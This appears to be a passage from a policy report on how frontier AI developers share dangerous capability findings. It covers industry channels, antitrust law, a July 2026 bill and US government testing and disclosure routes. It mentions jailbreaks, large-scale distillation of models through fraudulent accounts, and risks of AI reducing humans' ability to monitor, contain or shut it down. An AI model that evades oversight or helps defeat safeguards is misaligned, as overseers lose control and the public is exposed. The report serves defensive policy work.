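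The best available clue to whether the AI-ISAC is working is from June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told the House subcommittee on cybersecurity that the existing channels included developers' agreements with the government, the FMF's exchange, and established ISACs and similar bodies, but he did not name an AI-ISAC. He also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new" ones. This is a weak sign that the AI-ISAC was not yet working, and it does not cover the months since. A developer that hopes to use the centre should ask the department who runs it, who may join and when it sent its first warning.

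Even a working AI-ISAC would not replace an exchange between developers. Its planned audience includes power companies and hospitals, which need to know what kind of attack to expect and how to prepare. They have little use for the transcripts and test methods that another developer would want.

### The talks of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been dealing with each other directly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed on 15 September 2026 that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief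 executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that in July he proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

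By late September the companies had tentatively named their group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

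According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, the planners were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself and had not decided how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though a developer could be included later if its model were capable enough.

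The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than the reported details justify. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The companies have not said what powers SAFA would have. If membership is voluntary and no regulator supervises it, SAFA will lack much of what makes FINRA effective. The reported plans also do not mention a channel for exchanging dangerous capability findings. Common testing standards would still help with that exchange by making it easier for a company to interpret a rival's results.

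Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. The same objection applies to sharing findings, because a company outside the group will not hear about a jailbreak that works on its models, and its customers may suffer as a result.

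September's White House accord gives xAI and Nvidia, which are not FMF members, another way to meet their rivals. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. These meetings could introduce xAI's safety staff to their counterparts at other companies. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but an agreement to discuss standards does not require the signatories to share their findings.

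### When a channel exists only on paper

Critics of the FMF agreement complain that they cannot read it, because the FMF has published the categories and permitted uses but not the text. The agreement is also voluntary, so a member could perhaps keep every capability finding to itself without breaking it. The FMF answers that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. That is a good reason to keep the findings secret, but a poor one for withholding the agreement's text, which would be of little use to an attacker once the contact details and security arrangements were removed.

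The FMF describes legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It does not explain how it would discover that a member had misused a rival's material, which members would want to know before sharing anything valuable.

Critics also point out that some developers are not members, including xAI and all the Chinese companies. The FMF replies that it began with the frontier AI companies most directly involved in building safeguards and intends to add others. Starting small made sense, since six companies can build trust more easily than twenty. But that explanation becomes less convincing the longer the membership stays the same.

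Finally, the FMF has not published a count of the capability findings its members have shared. Meserole's testimony suggests a partial reason, since he wants channels to favour meaningful information over volume. He is right that a company could inflate a total with trivial reports, but a yearly count for each category would still show whether members share capability findings at all or only jailbreaks. Monthly counts would be riskier because readers might link a single report to a company's latest model.

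The FMF's exchange may work despite these gaps, and its members may have good evidence that it does, but suspicion is reasonable. 李 cites a person involved in the FMF's work who thinks that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry about AI, without necessarily solving the problem.

Someone with access to a channel can test it fairly quickly. They can start by asking the people who build safeguards, not the policy staff, whom they would call at a rival company. If those people don't know, the channel probably doesn't work in practice. The tester can then send a harmless message on a Friday evening and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can change a safeguard, ignoring any automatic receipt.

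The channel's log should show several companies sending material and recipients acting on it, for example by adding a test or blocking a jailbreak. It should also include some unwelcome news. If companies use the channel only to announce what they have already published, as with the FMF's early notifications, members save some reading but learn nothing confidential.

A month without messages is weak evidence that members are withholding findings, because companies do not discover a new dangerous capability every few weeks. Comparing the log with members' system cards is more revealing. If a card describes a serious new capability that no earlier message in the log mentions, the company's rivals learned of the danger at the same time as the public.

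## Keeping exchanges within competition law

Competition authorities look for private messages between rival companies when they suspect a cartel, and confidential sharing among developers produces such messages. Company lawyers therefore want to know which messages are safe before anyone sends one. Under current American law, developers can probably share most dangerous capability findings if they leave out their commercial plans. Agreeing to act together on a finding, for example by postponing a release, is much riskier.

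### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains someone. A violation requires an agreement between at least two parties, so a developer that postpones a model because of its own test results does not break section 1, even if its rivals independently do the same.

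*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually apply one of two standards to agreements between competitors. Some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit how much the companies produce or sell, are illegal "per se", meaning that the court does not ask whether they did any harm or had a good motive. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, studying the market and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

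Public safety does not clearly count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who jointly delayed their models could face the same objection. Sharing a jailbreak is easier to defend, because each developer can then sell a safer product and still compete with the others.

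The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust lawsuits, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses. States and private plaintiffs could still sue, so a federal administration that supports these exchanges removes only part of the legal risk.

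### Why an exchange can be illegal without a price agreement

In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. They had not agreed what to charge, but the Supreme Court still found a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Their understanding that they would answer each other's requests counted as an agreement, and the exchange had stabilized prices in a market with few sellers.

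Courts now usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason. They look at how many competitors there are, how recent and specific the information is, whether it is public and whether it concerns future plans. Several of these factors count against exchanges among frontier AI developers. If three developers learn from each other that none will have a stronger model before spring, each can raise its prices or delay an expensive launch without having promised the others anything.

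Felstead lists projected release dates and pricing plans among the commercially sensitive details that a safety exchange might reveal. He adds that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer such details even if nobody mentions them.

### The same exchange in Europe and Britain

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the uncertainty of competition with cooperation, even if they haven't agreed on anything. Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a nearly identical rule. Authorities in both places can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and they can act against American companies whose conduct affects their markets.

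European courts are especially strict when competitors share future plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a case about mobile operators that had discussed cutting dealers' commissions, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to break competition law. The court also presumes that companies still active in the market use what they heard. A recipient that keeps quiet is therefore at risk, and should object openly or report the disclosure to the authorities. In *Banco BPN* (2024), which concerned Portuguese banks that had told each other about planned loan terms, the court confirmed that an exchange can break the law by its very nature, in which case the authority does not have to prove harmful effects.

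Sharing a jailbreak or a test method carries much less risk under competition law because it reveals little about how a rival will behave in the market. If an authority objects, the companies can defend the exchange by proving that it contributes to technical progress or better products, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. British law has an equivalent defence.

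Companies in both places generally have to assess for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law. The European Commission can issue a guidance letter on a new kind of question, and a developer could ask for one about sharing AI findings. An American exemption would not bind either authority, so a channel with members or customers in Europe must also satisfy European law.

### Five exchanges, from safest to riskiest

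| What the companies exchange | Legal risk | Main reason | How to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard weakness | Low | It is technical, and each recipient can repair its own model | Leave out customers' names and the cost of the repair |
| A capability score for a released model | Low | Rivals can buy access and test the model themselves | Send the test conditions with the score, and no sales data |
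| A capability score for an unreleased model | Moderate | It shows how far a rival has got and may hint at a launch | Describe the danger and the test, without the product's name or timetable |
| A planned release date | High | It reveals future competitive behaviour, and few recipients need it for safety | Tell the government, or wait until the date is public |
| An agreement to delay release | Very high | A court may treat it as a restriction of output, illegal in itself | Let each company decide alone, or have the law require the delay |

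The developer in the worked example has two findings to send. Its lawyers should have little difficulty with the jailbreak, because it is a safeguard weakness. The 25-point gain in volunteers' success rate needs more care if the model is still unreleased. Rivals need to know that models of roughly this strength can help beginners and how to test for it, but not that the launch is planned for March or which version customers will get.

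If three companies receive the finding on Monday and all postpone their launches on Friday, a plaintiff will suspect a secret agreement. Each company should therefore decide for itself what to do and write down its reasons before contacting the others again. This record is more believable if product planners have no access to the shared material.

### When a warning becomes a joint pause

Some safety proposals link the sharing of findings to a pause in development. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a dangerous capability evaluation should stop work on it and notify other developers. They would stop work on similar models while the first developer investigated, and everyone would resume once safety thresholds had been met. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme.

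| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, although the public may press them to pause | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to warn each other of failed tests and then pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose warning about any company's model makes the others pause | Still resembles a joint limit on output, but an independent auditor and objective tests help the case for the rule of reason |
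| Pausing requirement | Compliance with a law or regulation | None, if the law requires the pause |

The same warning carries much more risk under competition law if its recipients have promised to stop work when they receive it. An exchange agreement should therefore state that members remain free to ignore a finding, even though that may sound uncomfortable in a safety document.

### Existing protections and their gaps

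Companies once had similar doubts about sharing news of cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust was no "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices and business plans. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak or a test method. But the statement concerns cybersecurity, and private plaintiffs and states can still sue despite it.

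According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the following year. The Act lets private companies exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law, but it does not permit them to exchange prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning".

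A newly discovered software flaw fits this wording well, and a jailbreak arguably does too, since it defeats a security control. A finding that a model helps beginners with biology does not fit. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover current AI risks, while Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees "some merit" in applying it to relevant research shared between labs. Both say Congress should settle the matter.

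The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Exchanges made while it was in force remain protected, but a company's lawyers must confirm that Congress has renewed the Act before relying on it for any exchange after September 2026.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers weaker protection for a wider range of work. Courts must judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple that amount. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks it would probably protect the joint design of safety tests. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, as well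 as exchanges about prices or sales that the research does not reasonably require.

Just Security considers this law mostly unhelpful because AI researchers need to act quickly, often without a formal contract. That objection is fair for an urgent call between two labs, but less convincing for a standing exchange such as the FMF's, which already has a written agreement. The law also protects organisations that develop technical standards, which might interest the founders of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This protection does not extend to participating companies, and the organisation must follow open and balanced procedures.

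Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start sharing findings. The department may answer that it has no present intention of suing, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. The first answer leaves the department free to change its mind and does not bind anyone else. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both procedures often take months, which is too long when a jailbreak is spreading.

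But a group of developers could request a letter about its procedures long before it has a finding to share. The request could describe the categories of information, the people who may see them and the ban on sharing commercial plans, without containing anything dangerous. Felstead sees no legal barrier to such a request. He suggests companies may fear that the department will decline to answer and leave them worse off.

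Until December 2024, lawyers could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies had issued in 2000. The guidelines described how the agencies would assess a joint project and set out "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. One covered companies whose combined market share was no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated, which removed a useful explanation of their thinking, but Felstead doubts that the leading AI developers would have qualified for the safety zones anyway.

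The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research groups urged them to cover AI security in it. They had apparently not published the replacement by mid-November 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous comments from antitrust experts, appeared that month, and many contributors were still asking for guidance.

### Model copying as a test of legal fear

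Developers often cite antitrust law as a reason for not working together, but they may also prefer to keep their secrets. Their response to distillation helps distinguish these explanations. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. It has many legitimate uses, but in hostile cases a company collects another developer's outputs on a large scale, in breach of that developer's terms. A bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns.

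The copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and anyone can modify it if its maker releases it openly. Meserole, of the FMF, told Congress that American developers' lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. The companies therefore have both safety and commercial reasons to share information about distillation. Each sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, while a copier can spread its requests across several.

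Yet they have barely done so. At the June hearing, Meserole said that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that the same concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. The Trump administration had promised two months earlier to help companies coordinate against these attacks, but that general promise was evidently not enough to reassure their lawyers.

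This is good evidence that legal fears can stop an exchange the companies want, but weaker evidence that they block the sharing of dangerous capability findings. To counter distillation, rivals might jointly refuse a customer, which could look like a boycott, or jointly limit access to new models, which could look like a restriction of output. Companies can warn each other about a jailbreak without doing either, and members of the FMF exchanged jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities in the same period, under the same law.

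The witnesses also have an interest in the outcome. Meserole avoided advocating specific policies in his written testimony, but he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation. The Just Security article supports a bill on the subject that its writers helped to shape. It reports that employees of leading developers often blame company lawyers in off-the-record meetings, but outsiders cannot check this. It also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

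In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would draw scrutiny from regulators. They may just as well have wanted to protect their trade secrets. Neither he nor Just Security cites a lawsuit over an exchange of AI safety findings, so the fear seems to come from uncertainty about the law rather than from past enforcement.

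### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, together with two members of the House. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* protects cooperation on six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
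- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control, with serious consequences for security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
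- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Most findings about dangerous capabilities would fall under the second item. Companies could exchange information about any of these risks, and help each other with staff, software or equipment, if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve another purpose. Recipients would need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of the material.

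The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company can still be sued and must then prove that it more likely than not met the conditions. A log, a list of authorised readers and a written reason for each message would be valuable evidence. A company that had passed a rival's finding to its product team would find it much harder to prove its case.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce one of the six risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The department would keep the notice secret. The companies would not have to wait for a reply or get approval.

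The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The companies could rely on the exemption only if they proved good faith and exclusive purpose. Even then, it would not protect them from an injunction if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This could happen if a joint delay by American companies gave a less careful developer time to catch up.

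The bill is less strict about commercial plans than the 2015 law on which it is modelled. It does not permit companies that share information to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange price or cost data. But it leaves out the older law's reference to future competitive planning, so a company could argue that it had to disclose a release date for security reasons. Restoring that reference for ordinary exchanges, with an exception for delays notified to the Justice Department, would make the bill harder to abuse.

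Schiff and Banks had already tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill through an amendment they submitted on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026, on the pages that begin with *Senate Resolution 801*). The amendment would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate strategies for a delay. Ten days later, the separate bill went further and allowed them to "enter into agreements". It also put the threat from foreign countries first in the list and added distillation to it.

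*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by mid-November, when the Chamber's contributors were still discussing an exemption as a proposal. Developers should check the final defence bill but should not plan an exchange around protection Congress has yet to grant.

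### The dispute over an exemption

The argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals slow AI development together. Within days, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks new rules would keep out challengers, and an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other. He described this as his personal opinion.

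Ferguson's earlier remarks help explain his reaction. In August he had called competition between model developers healthy and pointed to their near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to release models more slowly would weaken the competition he had praised.

By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", a business term for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks.

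The Chamber's contributors were less hostile to cooperation, but nearly all opposed a special exemption. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon cite other social goals to do the same. Several preferred guidance or a business review letter, which the agencies can withdraw more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and has not named the contributors, so readers cannot tell how representative they are. It asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, not about sharing findings.

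Most of this criticism is about a joint slowdown. It is persuasive there because the companies deciding how much to limit competition for safety would also benefit from limiting it. Supporters can answer that a company cannot slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, and that current law makes it hard for companies to slow down together. The bill tries to address the criticism through advance notice and injunctions, but officials would still have to judge the companies' motives from information that the companies mostly control.

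Sharing a jailbreak or a test result raises different concerns. Members of a closed group could use safety meetings to learn about each other's products, or could leave outsiders unwarned. Organisers can address both problems without an exemption from competition law. They can deal with the first by excluding commercial plans from discussion and letting a lawyer inspect the log. They can also send urgent warnings to any developer whose model may have the same weakness, whether or not that developer is a member.

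Some lawyers think companies already have enough freedom to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room to do so than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. OpenAI's policy chief took a similar view in September, seeing no need for a waiver. Felstead also expects most safety collaborations to survive a legal challenge, but he warns that companies may avoid them anyway because a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

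Guidance from the two agencies on dangerous capability findings would be a sensible first step. It could list the technical information that developers may share and the commercial details they must leave out. Ferguson may be open to this, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and the experience of 2014 and 2015 suggests that some companies would still want a statute. Congress could then pass the bill's protection for sharing without its protection for joint delays. This seems more plausible because the list of permitted actions in the sponsors' summary mentions threat information and assistance but not joint delays.

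A developer that believes every company should postpone a certain kind of model can give its evidence to the government instead of proposing the delay to its rivals. The government can then approach each company separately. The companies should also answer separately, because an official's encouragement does not make an agreement between them legal.

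## Telling a government voluntarily

A developer that shares a finding with the government instead of with its rivals avoids most of the antitrust risk. But the government can take the developer's model off the market, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

No single American office accepts every kind of dangerous capability finding, so a developer first has to work out where its own belongs.

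| Finding | Where to take it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model can carry out cyberattacks with little human help | CAISI, and the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Test the model before release and help choose its first users |
| The model has found a flaw in someone else's software | The software's maker, and the federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | Confirm the flaw and coordinate the fix |
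| A jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards | CAISI | Test the repaired safeguards |
| The model helps people make biological or chemical weapons | CAISI | Bring in specialists from other agencies |

### CAISI's agreements

Developers usually contact CAISI first. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Under its old name, the centre reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

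The two older agreements continue as updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such memoranda often record intentions without binding either side, so a developer should find out which promises it could enforce.

Under an agreement, the developer gives CAISI access to a model before release. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none. Testers need this version to learn what the model could do if a jailbreak succeeded, and the normal version to learn how hard the model is to jailbreak. In the worked example, a tester who saw only the protected model would barely have noticed the danger.

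Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that CAISI convenes. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce had grown by May 2026. The developer can use the feedback to change its product before launch, and CAISI may test the model again after release.

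The taskforce saves a developer from finding the right expert in each agency. It also means a finding sent to a standards body may reach the NSA, which has its own uses for new ways to break into computers. Before sending anything, the developer should ask who will read it and whether CAISI will seek consent before passing it on.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST has not said how many uncovered a serious danger or led a developer to change something. It also has not described a procedure for warning one developer about a weakness found in another's model, so a developer that wants its rivals to know must still tell them itself.

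### The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3(b) gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model. The 30 days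 end at this limited release, which may come well before the public one.

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not specify them. The requirements on use deserve the most attention from a developer's lawyers because they could limit what an agency may do with what it learns. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that wants a remedy for a leak needs a separate signed agreement.

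The White House showed companies the finished framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework requires secure storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, and it limits the number of government employees with access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release. Such models are closer to what the public will get, but testing them so late leaves little time to fix any problems found.

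The reported framework covers only closed models, which the public cannot download. It does not cover a developer about to release an open model with similar abilities, even though nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. That developer could still approach CAISI.

A month later, people familiar with the framework told Axios for a September report, *Scoop* (2026), that it was still unclear how companies should engage the government, who would review the models and what exactly a covered frontier model was. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". A White House official said work with the industry to implement the framework was continuing.

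Accounts also differ on how freely developers can choose their early users. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide themselves who could use their strongest cyber models. In July, sources told CNBC that the companies' partner lists now needed explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Section 3(c) of the order supports the official, since it rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence.

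The order does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out while the two sides still disagree. Formally, the developer can go ahead. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would slow innovation.

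### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the same order directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws so that participants do not all scan the same programs. It also confirms the flaws they find, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute the fixes.

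The government launched the Gold Eagle initiative on 14 July. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) reports that the initiative had already begun to receive and rank security flaws from several industries, but gives no numbers.

Gold Eagle is a good place to report the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra discovered during Irregular's test, but a poor place to report that Astra can discover them. A browser's maker can patch a flaw, but no software patch removes a model's ability to find others.

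A sender should also ask how long a finding will stay secret. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), notes that the announcement names no participating companies and sets no limit on how long they may keep a flaw secret. The announcement also does not specify whether a software maker may warn its own customers, or whether anyone has promised to write or install a fix. Until the government settles these points, a developer should also report each flaw directly to the software's maker.

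CISA's capacity is another worry. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials by June. Finding vulnerabilities faster does little good if nobody is available to help hospitals and water companies install the patches.

### Biology and chemistry

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave beginners serious help with a pathogen would not reach the threshold. The "national security risks" in the reported definition might include biology, but the order gives officials no test for it.

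CAISI therefore remains the main federal route for biological and chemical findings. Its agreements cover national security risks in general, and TRAINS can draw on health scientists as well as weapons experts. CAISI is also working on how to measure such risks, and NIST is taking comments on the draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* until 22 February 2027.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, considers voluntary sharing far from enough. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she writes that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks. She accepts that CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum can help through voluntary exchange and unclassified tests. But she also wants a permanent, classified channel that carries information both ways, so that developers learn what real attackers are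 trying to do. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to provide it, starting with biology.

Hersman also points out that export and nonproliferation laws restrict the sharing of weapons-related information, so a company that sends a controlled finding to the wrong person could face civil or criminal penalties. Its lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to report. A developer can reduce this risk by first telling CAISI only the field, the type of test and the seriousness of the result. It can send the procedure and transcripts once both sides have agreed on who may receive them and by what route.

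### The early-warning system proposed in 2024

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a more complete system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, two years before the executive order. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. They wanted defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learned of a dangerous AI capability.

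In their scheme, parts of which now exist, a finder reports the capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator triages the reports by seriousness and sends the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on them.

| Step | The proposal | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Developers, government testers, outside evaluators and independent researchers report capabilities | Exists; Anthropic also planned a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks |
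| Coordinator | One federal office receives all the reports | Partly exists; CAISI handles model testing and Gold Eagle handles software flaws |
| Triage | Reports use common terms and a common way of setting priorities | Gold Eagle ranks software flaws, and several companies are drafting a scale for jailbreaks; biology has no public equivalent |
| Distribution | The coordinator passes serious reports to agencies and companies | TRAINS links the agencies; no announced procedure takes a report from CAISI to other developers |
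| Response | A lead agency and a working group handle each type of threat | Partly exists for cyberattacks; Hersman still sees a gap for biology |

In a shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, three members of the team (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) estimated that the coordinator could handle 100 to 1,000 reports with 15 staff and $8 million a year. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one report prevents a major attack. Most reports would come from five to ten companies at first.

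The memo recommended putting the office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). At the time, developers had to send BIS their safety test results under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS also runs export controls, and in June 2026 it used them against Anthropic, so companies would probably hesitate to confide in it. The memo had listed CAISI as an alternative, partly because companies might worry less about reporting to a body that does not regulate them. That argument looks much stronger now, although CAISI and BIS both still answer to the Commerce Secretary.

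Both papers recommended mandatory as well as voluntary reporting. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected some companies to withhold information for fear of losing trade secrets or attracting regulators' attention. They suggested written agreements that would keep a report confidential and prevent its use in antitrust cases.

### What freedom of information law protects

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the Act.

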